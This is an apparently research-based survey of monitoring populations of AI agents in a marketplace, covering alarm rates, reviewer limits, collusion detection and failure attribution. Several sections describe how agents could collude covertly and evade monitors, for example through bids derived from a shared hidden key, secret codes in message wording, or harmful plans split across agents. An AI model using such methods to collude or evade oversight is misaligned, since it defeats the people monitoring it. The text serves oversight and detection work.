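With 75 hours of reading time, the operator can handle a false-alarm rate of at most about 3%, and only if the reviewers do nothing else. Pramod and colleagues allow up to 10% when they compare monitors. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but in the marketplace, reviewing that many false alarms would take more than three times the available hours.

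Benchmarks can make alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in use. Experts marked about 52.5% of the 568 agent conversations in R-Judge, a collection analysed in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), as risky. If a filter had 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, about 99% of its alarms would be correct there, compared with 8% in the marketplace. Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate because misuse is rare outside benchmarks and neither figure depends on how common the bad cases are.

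An alarm may also come too late. Pramod and colleagues count an alarm as successful only if it comes after the agent's first harmful commitment and before the agent completes the harmful goal. In their traces of agents that followed malicious instructions hidden in tool results, the median window was two messages. People reviewing a queue could not respond that quickly, so the operator would need to hold a flagged order automatically until somebody had read the trace.

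The bad trace that the filter misses is harder to catch, because no alarm sends it to a reviewer. After reading 109 alarms, the reviewers have time for about 190 of the 9,891 traces that the filter passed. If they choose at random, they have about a 2% chance of finding the missed one. The operator therefore can't measure the filter's recall from a week of real cases, and would have to plant some traces known to be bad.

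Reading a random sample of traces is still useful for correcting the filter's overall count. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* describes tests in which a model judges every conversation, experts label 100 of them, and the difference between their judgments on those 100 is used to correct the model's total. Suppose that a filter flags 3.5% of all traces. Reviewers read a random 200, of which the filter flagged six (3%), and find that two (1%) are bad. The filter overstates the rate by two percentage points in this sample, so the corrected estimate for all traces is 1.5%.

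Selective review can miss changes that full review would catch. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways of detecting a change in an AI system's quality, using a cheap judge backed up by a stronger, more expensive one. Calling the strong judge mainly when something looked wrong cost 28% as much as calling it every time, but missed the change in 53% of runs. Calling it at a fixed rate cost 33% as much and missed the change in 50% of runs, compared with 2% for full review. The test used a deliberately difficult change, so the gap may be narrower for an obvious one.

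### Estimating how many agents are missing from the list

Sampling and filtering cannot reach an agent that has left no trace, but the operator can estimate how many such agents exist with capture-recapture, a method ecologists developed to count wild animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then check what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose the operator wants to count the helper agents that firms have started without registering them. The price index publisher's log lists 80 of them and a freight-quote service's log lists 60, with 48 in both. The publisher's log therefore includes 48 of the freight service's 60, or 80%. If it also includes 80% of all helpers, there are 100 in total. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 80 × 60 / 48 = 100. The logs together list 92 different agents, so about eight are missing from both.

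This works only if appearing in one log doesn't affect an agent's chance of appearing in the other. If another 50 helpers got their prices and freight quotes from a private service, they would appear in neither log, so the estimate would still be 100 when the true number was 150. Even without such a group, the estimate is too low if appearing in one log makes the odds of appearing in the other five times as high. About 40 agents are then missing from both logs instead of eight, and the true total is 132.

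Agents that hide from one log, which are the ones the operator most wants to count, probably hide from others too, so the operator should usually treat 100 as a low estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If the logs came from two rival price services and most agents used only one, the overlap might be 12 and the estimate 400. Mismatched identifiers also raise the estimate. If the operator missed eight of the 48 matches, it would estimate 120. A third log helps to show whether two of the logs depend on each other, but it can't reveal agents that avoid all three.

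### The limits of human reviewers

A reviewer who dismissed all 109 of the week's alarms without reading them would be right 92% of the time. The calculations so far assume that reviewers read carefully and judge correctly, but recent evidence gives reasons to doubt this.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers in July and August 2025. The developers rarely watched their agents live and relied mostly on checking the finished work. Many took shortcuts in those checks. They treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that code was correct, skimmed summaries, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know well. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. Others checked thoroughly, including one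 who read every line of code for serious projects.

One developer gave the same task to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. An overseer of a population should be wary of this, since agents may agree only because they run on the same model.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to an impossible workload rather than laziness. They studied only 17 developers, 12 of whom worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, which made live monitoring less necessary. They were checking their own agents' work, whereas the marketplace's reviewers would be looking for misconduct by other firms' agents.

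Better tools can make reading faster. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about agents' traces, using either a new visual display or an existing dashboard. With the new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, and accuracy rose from 80% to 93%, although one very low score with the dashboard accounts for part of that rise. If reading whole traces sped up by the same proportion, the marketplace's reviewers could read about 480 a week, and their chance of drawing at least one of 10 bad traces at random would rise from 26% to 39%.

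That may be optimistic, because the participants knew what they were looking for and had guidance on where to find it. A reviewer looking for misconduct may not know what question to ask.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automation weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve one request after another stop paying close attention (approval fatigue), and people who no longer do a task themselves lose the knowledge they need to notice when it goes wrong. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to take over in an emergency. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of a project manager who approves an agent's technical designs based on budget and schedule,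 but lacks the engineering background to judge whether they are secure.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that agents that nearly always work are harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent. It also notes that reviewing every action would remove much of the benefit of delegating to an agent.

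The argument is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it from AI agents. The position paper by Mitchell and colleagues draws largely on studies of other kinds of automation, and for agents it relies on the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues. Samir Passi co-authored all three works, so they aren't fully independent. An experiment that tracked reviewers' accuracy over several months would be much more convincing.

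The precautions are easy enough to take anyway. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and giving them work that keeps their skills up. They also note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The marketplace operator could therefore hide the filter's score until the reviewer has reached a verdict, and mix random traces in with the alarms. Passi and Singh add that reviewers need enough time and authority to act on what they find, so the marketplace's reviewers should be able to hold a suspicious order.

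An overseer can also use fewer agents, so that there is less to monitor. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models a supervisor who sees only a team's total output, with random error. The variance of the error is G(n)σ²/m, where n is the number of agents, σ² is the underlying noise and m is monitoring effort. Doubling the effort halves the variance, so each extra unit of effort helps less than the one before. G(n) grows more than proportionally with n. If G(n) is n², for example, halving the team with the same effort cuts the variance to a quarter. In the model, the best response to noisier measurement is a smaller team.

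Ray's model is purely theoretical and treats the agents as identical. It also doesn't address which traces to read, since the supervisor sees only one total. The marketplace operator doesn't choose how many agents its customers run, but it could limit how many each firm brings and admit more only when it has enough reviewers to monitor them.

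## Detecting coordination from messages and actions

To find out whether agents such as the three paper buyers are coordinating, the marketplace operator has to compare what several agents say and do, without access to their models.

### Overhearing a cooperative team

Teams are easiest to monitor when their agents have nothing to hide. *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Overseer, a program that monitored a simulated evacuation in which 11 to 20 agents planned routes and flew helicopters. Regular status reports from 11 agents would have required about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Overseer instead used the roughly 100 messages that the agents already sent one another, and inferred what each agent was doing between messages.

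Overseer starts with a plan library, which lists the steps the team may take, their possible order and who carries out each one. It keeps a probability for every step. When a message announces that step X has begun, Overseer multiplies three probabilities for each step W that could have come just before: that the team had just finished W, that X follows W, and that an agent would announce the change. The helicopters land twice, once to pick people up and once to drop them off, and Overseer uses these products to work out which landing a message probably refers to.

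The absence of a message is also evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the team has moved to its next step, and agents announce this step 90% of the time when they take it and never otherwise. If no message arrives, the chance that the team has moved on falls to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%.

When Overseer modelled each agent separately, it identified the team's state correctly less than 4% of the time. The full version assumed that teammates carry out a plan together, so it used each agent's message to update its estimate for all of them. With this assumption and information about timing and expected messages, average accuracy rose to 84%, compared with about 60% for human novices. Hiding 10% of the messages reduced accuracy by less than 8% in two of the three runs, and by slightly more than 10% in the third.

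These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agents tell the truth, don't encrypt their messages and don't try to deceive the monitor, and that the monitor has a correct plan library and knows how the team is organised. The fast version of Overseer can't represent two teammates who disagree about which shared plan they are following, although extra checks catch many such cases. Its predictions about messages, learned from successful runs, also worked less well in two runs where agents crashed or stopped responding.

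A firm in the marketplace could reasonably monitor its own purchasing team this way. But the marketplace's operator has no plan library for 20 firms, and buyers in a cartel wouldn't announce each step of their plan.

### What checks on single agents miss

Checking agents one at a time can miss a group's harmful plan because each agent shows only part of the evidence. Suppose each well-behaved agent's daily risk score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator investigates any score above 3. A harmful plan adds 6 points in total, split equally among the agents involved.

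| Agents sharing the plan | Points added to each score | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 1 | 13% |

If the operator knew which three agents to combine, it could add their scores and catch the plan 68% of the time, with the same false-alarm rate per test. Adding the scores of all 200 agents would catch it only 0.5% of the time, because the other 197 contribute so much noise. As with sampling, the operator needs some idea of which agents belong together. This calculation ignores the chance that the agents might reveal their plan while dividing up the work. Still, *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that monitoring each agent separately becomes less likely to catch any attacker as more agents coordinate.

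Sometimes the actions of each agent, viewed separately, provide no evidence of coordination. Suppose two agents each bid between €80 and €100 for a pallet of paper, with every price in that range equally likely. If they bid independently, the higher bid averages €93.33. If they always bid the same amount, it averages €90, so the supplier loses €3.33 a pallet. In both cases, each agent's own bids are spread evenly between €80 and €100.

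Bidding agents can collude without exchanging messages during the auctions if each computes the same hidden number from public data and a shared key. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that a test that reads only one agent's bids will flag this collusion exactly as often as it flags honest bidding, however much data it has. The proof requires the hidden number to change independently from one auction to the next. If the number depends on earlier auctions, it leaves a pattern in each agent's own bidding history. In the paper's simulations, a test that compared pairs of agents detected the collusion every time once it had enough data.

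### Measuring dependence between two bidders

Two agents' actions are statistically dependent if knowing what one did helps to predict what the other did. Mutual information measures how much it helps, in bits:

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a,b) is how often A takes action a while B takes action b, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each agent takes its action overall. The sum covers every combination of actions. If the agents act independently, p(a,b) equals p(a) × p(b), so every logarithm, and therefore the sum, is zero.

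Suppose two buying agents take part in 200 auctions, and the operator classes each bid as high or low.

| | B bids high | B bids low |
|---|---|---|
| A bids high | 82 | 18 |
| A bids low | 18 | 82 |

Each agent bids high half the time, so if their bids were independent, each cell would hold about 25% of the auctions. Instead, both bid high in 41% of them, which contributes 0.41 × log₂(0.41/0.25), or about 0.29 bits. Both bidding low contributes the same. Each of the other two cells holds 9% and contributes −0.13 bits. The total is 0.32 bits. It would reach its maximum of 1 bit if B's bid could always be predicted from A's.

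Chance is a poor explanation for this result. Two independent agents would exceed about 0.014 bits in only 5% of samples this size. Even if the operator tested all 19,900 pairs and wanted a 5% chance of any false alarm, the threshold would be only about 0.08 bits.

But a common cause could explain it entirely. Suppose both firms watch the public price index, which was high for half of the auctions, and the operator splits the table by whether the index was high.

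| | Both bid high | Only A bids high | Only B bids high | Both bid low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index high (100 auctions) | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Index low (100 auctions) | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |

When the index is high, each agent bids high 90% of the time. Two independent agents would both bid high in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of auctions, which matches the table. The mutual information within each row is zero. The agents' bids moved together only because the price of paper rose or fell for both of them.

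This correction works only if the operator knows the common cause and has a record of it. It can also hide real collusion. If the two firms had agreed to bid low whenever the index fell, splitting the data by the index would remove the evidence of their agreement.

Mutual information also can't detect the simplest kind of coordination. The three paper buyers stop at €92 every week, so seeing one agent's ceiling doesn't help predict another's. The mutual information between their ceilings is therefore zero, whether or not the agents have a secret agreement.

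Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava (2022), in *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games*, tested mutual information between players' actions as a sign of collusion. It detected varying levels of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and they extended the method to poker, where players see only part of the game. Rock-paper-scissors is a favourable case because a player facing a strong opponent can do no better than choose at random, so honest players have little reason to move together. Buyers of the same product have many reasons to move together even when they are not colluding.

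Collusion also requires more than dependence. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites a common definition with three parts: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the members at somebody else's expense. Mutual information doesn't establish any of these. *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (2013) comes closer to establishing the third by measuring how much players' actions benefit the suspected colluders, without assuming any particular pattern of play. The method worked in poker, where chips clearly measure advantage. The marketplace operator would have to estimate what each firm would have paid without the others' help.

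### Agents that share a model or an owner

A common model can also make agents' bids move together, and it is harder to correct for than a price index. Xu and colleagues had 20 models, each under three prompts, bid in simulated auctions, then removed the part of each bid that the details of the order could explain. The remainders had an average correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model and almost exactly zero between agents on different models. This weak same-model correlation arose without any agreement or contact between the agents. It tended to weaken as the researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random.

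Real markets can contain much stronger links. Xu and colleagues analysed 77,684 bids from 39 bidders in auctions for the right to assemble blocks of transactions on Ethereum, a public blockchain. Many of the bidders they treated as honest moved together, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate could flag only correlations above a cut-off between 0.50 and 0.81, depending on how they cleaned the data. More data wouldn't lower that cut-off, because the links between honest bidders are real.

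Some of those bidders were the same company under several names, which is legal. When Xu and colleagues traced 40 bidding identities to 23 operators, a standard measure of market concentration more than tripled. They conclude that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to separate lawful coordination from conspiracy.

The marketplace operator could count how many firms use each model fairly easily, since its plan requires each agent to declare its firm and model. If most of the 20 firms used the same model, suppliers would face fewer independent buyers than there are accounts. The count wouldn't show whether the three paper buyers had an agreement, but it could justify a remedy that doesn't depend on whether they had one.

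### Coordination that no pair reveals

Suppose agents A and B each bid high or low at random, and agent C bids high only when exactly one of them does. Any two of the bids look independent, with zero mutual information, but together they determine the third. Synergy is information that several agents' actions give together but none gives alone.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) looked for synergy in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. In each round, every agent guessed a whole number, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten reacted the same way, the total swung back and forth past the target, so the agents needed to react differently from one another. Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had a persona,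 and 200 with personas and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One test measures how well the group's total error predicts its error in the next round, then subtracts how well each agent's guess alone predicts it. A positive remainder indicates synergy, but a negative one doesn't rule it out, because agents that duplicate one another lower the score. To see what chance would produce, Riedl recalculated the scores after mixing up which agent had made which guess, and again after shifting each agent's guesses in time. Shifting the guesses preserves each agent's habits but breaks any alignment with the others.

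The combined evidence for synergy across all the groups was overwhelming, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a test at the 5% level, fewer than chance would normally produce. The combined evidence can still be significant if a few groups have very strong results. An overseer could conclude that such populations sometimes coordinate, but would have little idea which group to investigate.

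The instruction to think about others had the clearest effect. The guesses of three agents helped to predict the group's next error only in groups given this instruction, and even there the third agent's guesses added almost nothing to the prediction from the best pair. Comparing pairs would therefore have found most of the useful coordination in this experiment. This is encouraging for the operator, which has far fewer pairs to check than groups of three.

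The evidence comes from one guessing game, and information is difficult to estimate from such short runs. Riedl's agents were also supposed to coordinate. An overseer couldn't tell from a high synergy score whether a group was working well together or colluding.

### Testing the same agents repeatedly

An operator who tests an honest pair of agents every week with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm in 50 weeks. A sequential test avoids this by adding up the evidence over time and applying a single threshold to the total.

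Suppose honest buyers of the same product make matching bids, both high or both low, in 82% of auctions, while colluding buyers do so in 95%. The operator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.95/0.82, or about 1.16, after each match, and by 0.05/0.18, or about 0.28, after each mismatch. If the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, an honest pair has at most a 1% chance of triggering it, however long the operator watches. A colluding pair triggers it after about 60 auctions on average.

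To keep the same 1% limit across all 19,900 pairs, the operator would have to raise the threshold to about 2 million, and a colluding pair would then take about 190 auctions to reach it. The operator can act sooner if it first narrows the search to firms that buy the same product.

The guarantee also depends on the 82% figure being accurate. If honest firms that share a model make matching bids 90% of the time, their scores will drift upwards, and the test will eventually flag every such pair.

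In *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, Ghanem (2026) proposes setting the threshold from cases known to be free of collusion, so that the overseer doesn't have to assume a rate. The detector combines mutual information, tests that shuffle the agents' identities, and changes in wording, timing and tool calls. It is meant for populations with many owners and incomplete records, like the marketplace. But the paper's results are placeholders, so there is no evidence yet of how well the detector works. A real marketplace may also have few cases that everyone agrees are honest.

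### Reading messages and testing reactions

Colluding agents may say nothing incriminating. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some agents had secret instructions to push one of two options. In 57% of collusion attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote. Even the best monitor Mohsin and Rahman could build to track agents' public positions caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

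After the vote, a simple rule that looked for votes for the colluders' option achieved an AUROC of 0.990. AUROC is the chance that a monitor scores a random bad case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same rule detected nothing before the vote, when an overseer could still have intervened.

Reading the agents' reasoning may not solve the problem either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares the reasons pricing agents give for their decisions with the causes visible in their behaviour, and argues that monitoring the stated reasons can't detect collusion even when those reasons are accurate.

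*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) instead tests how agents react to a message. In a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers, two of the sellers share a secret code. If the first seller's message starts with S, the second should hold its asking price, and if it starts with L, the second should lower it. Everyone else sees an ordinary remark about the market.

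The test replays the partner's recorded prompt with the message reworded so that its meaning stays the same but its first letter changes. It then does the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions and notes. Suppose the partner holds its price in 90% of replays with the original message and 30% with the reworded one, and lowers it in the rest. Its behaviour has shifted by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the outsider's behaviour doesn't shift, the gap between the two shifts is 0.6, which suggests that the wording carried a private signal.

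Denamganaï ran the test in five kinds of market and also asked a language model to check all the sellers' messages for collusion.

| Market | Gap between partner and outsider | Markets the message reader flagged, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 | 9 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 | 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intentions | −0.10 | 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 | 6 |
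| Secret code and stated intentions | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 9 |

The gap was clearly above zero only in the markets with a code. The message reader flagged nearly everything, including nine markets where nobody had told the sellers to collude. The sellers in those nine markets had openly discussed minimum prices, which is arguably collusion, so some of these flags may have been right.

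The test misses major kinds of coordination. It doesn't detect sellers who cooperate because they share a bonus, and it wouldn't detect a code carried by the choice of topic, which survives rewording. Denamganaï used a single model, told it the code, and didn't let the colluders adapt to the test. The code was also written in the partner's prompt, so an overseer who had that prompt could have read the code there. The test would be more useful for a code that agents had learned in training and never written down. But the outsider is a copy of the same model, so it might know the code too, which would shrink the gap.

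To use the test, the marketplace operator would need the full inputs of the suspected agents and access to the same models. The firms could run the replays themselves and report only the gap, which would keep their instructions private, but a firm in a cartel could report a false figure. If the three paper buyers never exchanged messages, the operator would have no messages to reword and would have to change something else they react to, such as the bids they face.

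## Finding which agent caused a failure

An overseer that detects a failure usually wants to know which agent to repair, retrain or suspend, and at which step that agent went wrong. The answer depends on what the overseer means by "caused" and on what the records contain.

Suppose one firm in the marketplace runs three agents that publish a weekly price bulletin for its staff. The researcher copies the price of a pallet of paper from a supplier's page, but writes €29 instead of €92. The checker, whose job is to compare each figure with the supplier's page, approves the wrong figure. The writer then publishes it in the bulletin.

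### What counts as a cause

An action is a but-for cause of a failure if the failure would not have happened without it. This is a basic test of causation in law, and all three agents' actions pass it. The false price would not have gone out if the researcher had copied the figure correctly, the checker had caught the mistake, or the writer had held the bulletin back.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes a failure to the agent that made the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it would turn the failed run into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. In the bulletin example, the researcher made the decisive error.

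*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different rule for its benchmark, TraceElephant. It blames the earliest step at which failure became inevitable, taking each agent's role into account. If a later agent is supposed to catch a mistake, the group can still recover until that agent misses it. Responsibility for the bulletin therefore passes to the checker. The rule suits a developer choosing what to repair, because a better checker would also catch the researcher's next mistake.

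But it is hard to show that a failure was inevitable. The writer might have noticed that €29 was too low a price to be right, so the bulletin could still have been corrected after the check. The checker is responsible only because checking was its job. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents, is more cautious and uses "unrecoverable" only to mean that nobody observed the agent recover.

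Responsibility can also be a matter of degree. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of responsibility as 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the outcome depend on that agent. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, each supporter has a responsibility of 1, because any of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other votes must change before one supporter's vote matters, so each has a responsibility of 1/6. The degrees don't have to add up to 1. In the bulletin example, all three agents have a responsibility of 1, because the outcome already depends on each of them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments in which this measure predicted better than a simple counterfactual test how people assign responsibility within groups.

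A responsibility of 1 seems harsh on the writer, which had no reason to doubt an approved figure. Chockler and Halpern separately measure blame, which is roughly the responsibility an agent should have expected given what it knew when it acted. If the writer believed that 1% of approved figures were wrong, its blame is 0.01. If the checker approved the figure without looking, knowing that 10% of the researcher's figures were wrong and that the writer would publish them, its blame is 0.1. Chockler and Halpern add that what an agent should have known may matter more than what it did know. By that standard, the checker's blame is 1, because it should have opened the supplier's page and would then have known that the figure was wrong.

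Neither measure depends on intentions. If any one of the three paper buyers had bid more than €92, the supplier would have earned more. Each buyer therefore has a responsibility of 1 for the low price, whether or not the buyers had a secret agreement.

Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, divide responsibility into shares that add up to 1. The calculation starts with all three agents behaving correctly, then switches them one at a time to what they actually did. In each possible order, one agent's switch causes the failure, and an agent's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which its switch does so. The false price is published only after all three have switched, so the last switch causes the failure. Each agent is last in two of the six orders, so each gets 1/3. If the overseer decides that the writer was right to publish an approved figure, the writer's share falls to zero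 and the other two get 1/2 each.

### When two errors each suffice

Now suppose the writer also invents a price for toner after the check. The bulletin would still have contained a false price if the researcher and checker had done their jobs, or if the writer had invented nothing. By the but-for test, no single agent caused the failure.

Whether there is a decisive error depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues also correct the later actions, which removes the toner price the writer invented and leaves the researcher's mistake as the decisive error. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark but lets the rest of the run unfold from the corrected step. The writer would presumably still invent the price, so no single correction would fix the bulletin and there would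 be no decisive error.

*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers such cases by choosing the step whose correction reduces the failure most. For the bulletin, the overseer would have to decide how to measure the failure. Correcting either price helps equally if the overseer counts false prices, but if it counts money lost, correcting the price of the product the firm buys more of helps more.

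Under Chockler and Halpern's measure, all three agents now have a responsibility of 1/2. If the writer's invention is corrected, the outcome depends on both the researcher and the checker, and if the paper price is corrected, it depends on the writer. Shapley values assign more of the failure to the writer, whose error causes a failure by itself, while the other two errors cause one only in combination. When the three errors are added one at a time, the writer's error brings about the failure in four of the six possible orders, and each of the others does so in one.

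| Rule | One error passed along | Two errors that each suffice |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | Researcher | Researcher if later steps are corrected too, otherwise nobody |
| TraceElephant's rule | Checker | Checker |
| Chockler and Halpern's responsibility | 1 for each agent | 1/2 for each agent |
| Shapley value | 1/3 for each agent | Writer 2/3, researcher 1/6, checker 1/6 |

An overseer should choose a rule according to how it plans to use the result. To divide a fine among the agents' owners, it needs shares that add up to the total, as Shapley values do. To calculate these, however, it would need to know what would have happened under every combination of the agents' correct and actual behaviour. The number of combinations grows from eight with three agents to more than a million with 20.

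### What each agent could see

An agent's choice often depends on what other agents did earlier and on how much of that it could see. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) studies responsibility in models where each agent sees only part of what is going on, the same type of model that Hayler and colleagues used for their light-switch game.

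In an example from Triantafyllou and colleagues, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the victim's water or the victim's wine. An assassin watches, then poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. A leading definition of causation, by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote there would have saved the victim. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water instead. The definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose counts only the assassin's action as a cause.

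If the assassin had been unable to see the antidote and would have poisoned the wine anyway, the bodyguard's choice would have been a cause after all. So even a complete record of the agents' actions isn't enough to determine who caused the outcome. An investigator also needs to know what each agent could see.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also fix a flaw in Chockler and Halpern's measure, which lets an agent reduce its responsibility by having a backup plan. Suppose an assassin poisons the victim's water but would otherwise have made another attempt later. The assassin's responsibility is only 1/2, because preventing the death means changing both attempts, while an assassin with no backup plan has a responsibility of 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues don't count changes to an agent's own backup actions, so both assassins get 1. An overseer would probably want the same result for a purchasing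 agent that retries a forbidden order whenever the first attempt fails.

In simulations of the card game Goofspiel, correcting for the problems that Triantafyllou and colleagues identified changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by as much as 50% to 112% in total, depending on the method.

Finding all the causes takes a lot of computing. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) use a tree search to find them more efficiently. A bigger obstacle for an overseer is that the 2022 definitions assume complete knowledge of how the agents and their environment work, including the random events in the run. When chance plays a part, several models can fit the same behaviour equally well but differ in what they predict would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

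### Methods for reading a trace

Most methods use a language model to read the trace and identify the agent and step at fault. Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of doing this.

- In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole trace and gives one answer.
- In the step-by-step method, the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake.
- In binary search, the model decides which half of the trace contains the mistake, then looks only at that half, and repeats this until one step is left.

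Each method has a weakness. A model that reads everything at once can lose details in a long trace. A model that reads one step at a time can stop too early. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps, it has a 62% chance of stopping before it reaches a mistake at step 20. Binary search must make five correct choices to find one step among 32, so if each choice is right 80% of the time, it finds the step only 33% of the time.

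These methods treat a trace as a list of steps in time order. Other methods first build a dependency graph, which links each step to the earlier steps whose information it used. In the bulletin example, the graph would connect the researcher's €29 to the checker's approval and then to the published price, but would leave out an unrelated step about envelopes.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and follows the graph backwards. A language model then goes through the connected steps in time order and marks where an error enters, where later steps repeat it, and where an agent corrects it. The method separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress. This produces up to four suspect steps, and for each one the model judges, without rerunning the agents, whether a small repair would have prevented the failure.

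Wang and colleagues' DCFA connects two steps only if the model classifies the earlier one as both necessary and sufficient for the later one. *CoLFA* (2026) uses hand-overs between agents to group related steps before passing them to the model, which helps when several agents' work is interleaved.

### How accurate the methods are

Zhang and colleagues introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For 126 of the failures, an algorithm assembled a separate team of agents. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system. The agents were trying to answer real-world questions that require web searches and other tools.

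With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the all-at-once method was best at naming the responsible agent, and the step-by-step method was best at finding the step. All-at-once named the right agent 53.5% of the time but found the right step only 8.7% of the time. Step-by-step named the right agent 32% of the time and found the right step 14.2% of the time. These averages give the two groups of failures equal weight and combine tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. On the same basis, random guessing would find the right agent about 21% of the time and the right step about 12% of the time, so step-by-step was barely better than chance at finding the step.

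An operator that suspended the agent identified by the best method would suspend the wrong one nearly half the time. The methods are more useful across many failures. On the 58 Magentic-One logs, all three correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. The marketplace operator could use a count of the errors attributed to each agent to decide which one to investigate first.

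Agent accuracy is also a less strict measure than step accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent, because one agent often takes many steps.

Who&When's logs record what agents produced but not the inputs they were responding to. Chen and colleagues estimate that at least 21% of its failures can't be reliably attributed from such logs. To measure how much the missing inputs matter, they built TraceElephant from 220 failures in three systems. Each trace includes every agent's inputs, along with metadata such as the agent's instructions and tools and the design of the system. A language model could look up any part of the trace before answering.

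With full traces, the model named the right agent in 66% of failures and the right step in 30%. When Chen and colleagues hid the inputs and metadata, accuracy fell to 54% for agents and 17% for steps. Hiding only the inputs reduced step accuracy to 19%, while hiding only the metadata reduced it to 23%. This is good evidence that agents' inputs are worth keeping.

They also tested a method that re-runs part of the task. The model proposes up to three suspect steps and says what each should have produced. The software replays the task up to a suspect step, changes that step's input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. This raised accuracy to 67% for identifying the agent and 33% for identifying the step. The gain in step accuracy means the method found the right step in about six more of the 220 failures. Because the replays stopped before the end of the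 task, they test whether the agent's behaviour improves over those three steps, and don't show that the correction would have prevented the failure.

All these figures come from GPT-4o when it was given the correct answer. Without that answer, accuracy was 59% and 26% with full traces, and 61% and 28% with re-running.

Early mistakes were particularly hard to find, perhaps because a bad plan can cause no visible trouble until much later. In Magentic-One, step accuracy was 52% for mistakes in the last third of a run but 8% for those in the first third.

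### How far to trust the labels

These scores measure agreement with human labels, and people find the task hard too. Who&When's three annotators spent about 84 hours in total on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers. At that rate, labelling 100 bad traces a week would take the marketplace's reviewers about 46 of their 75 hours.

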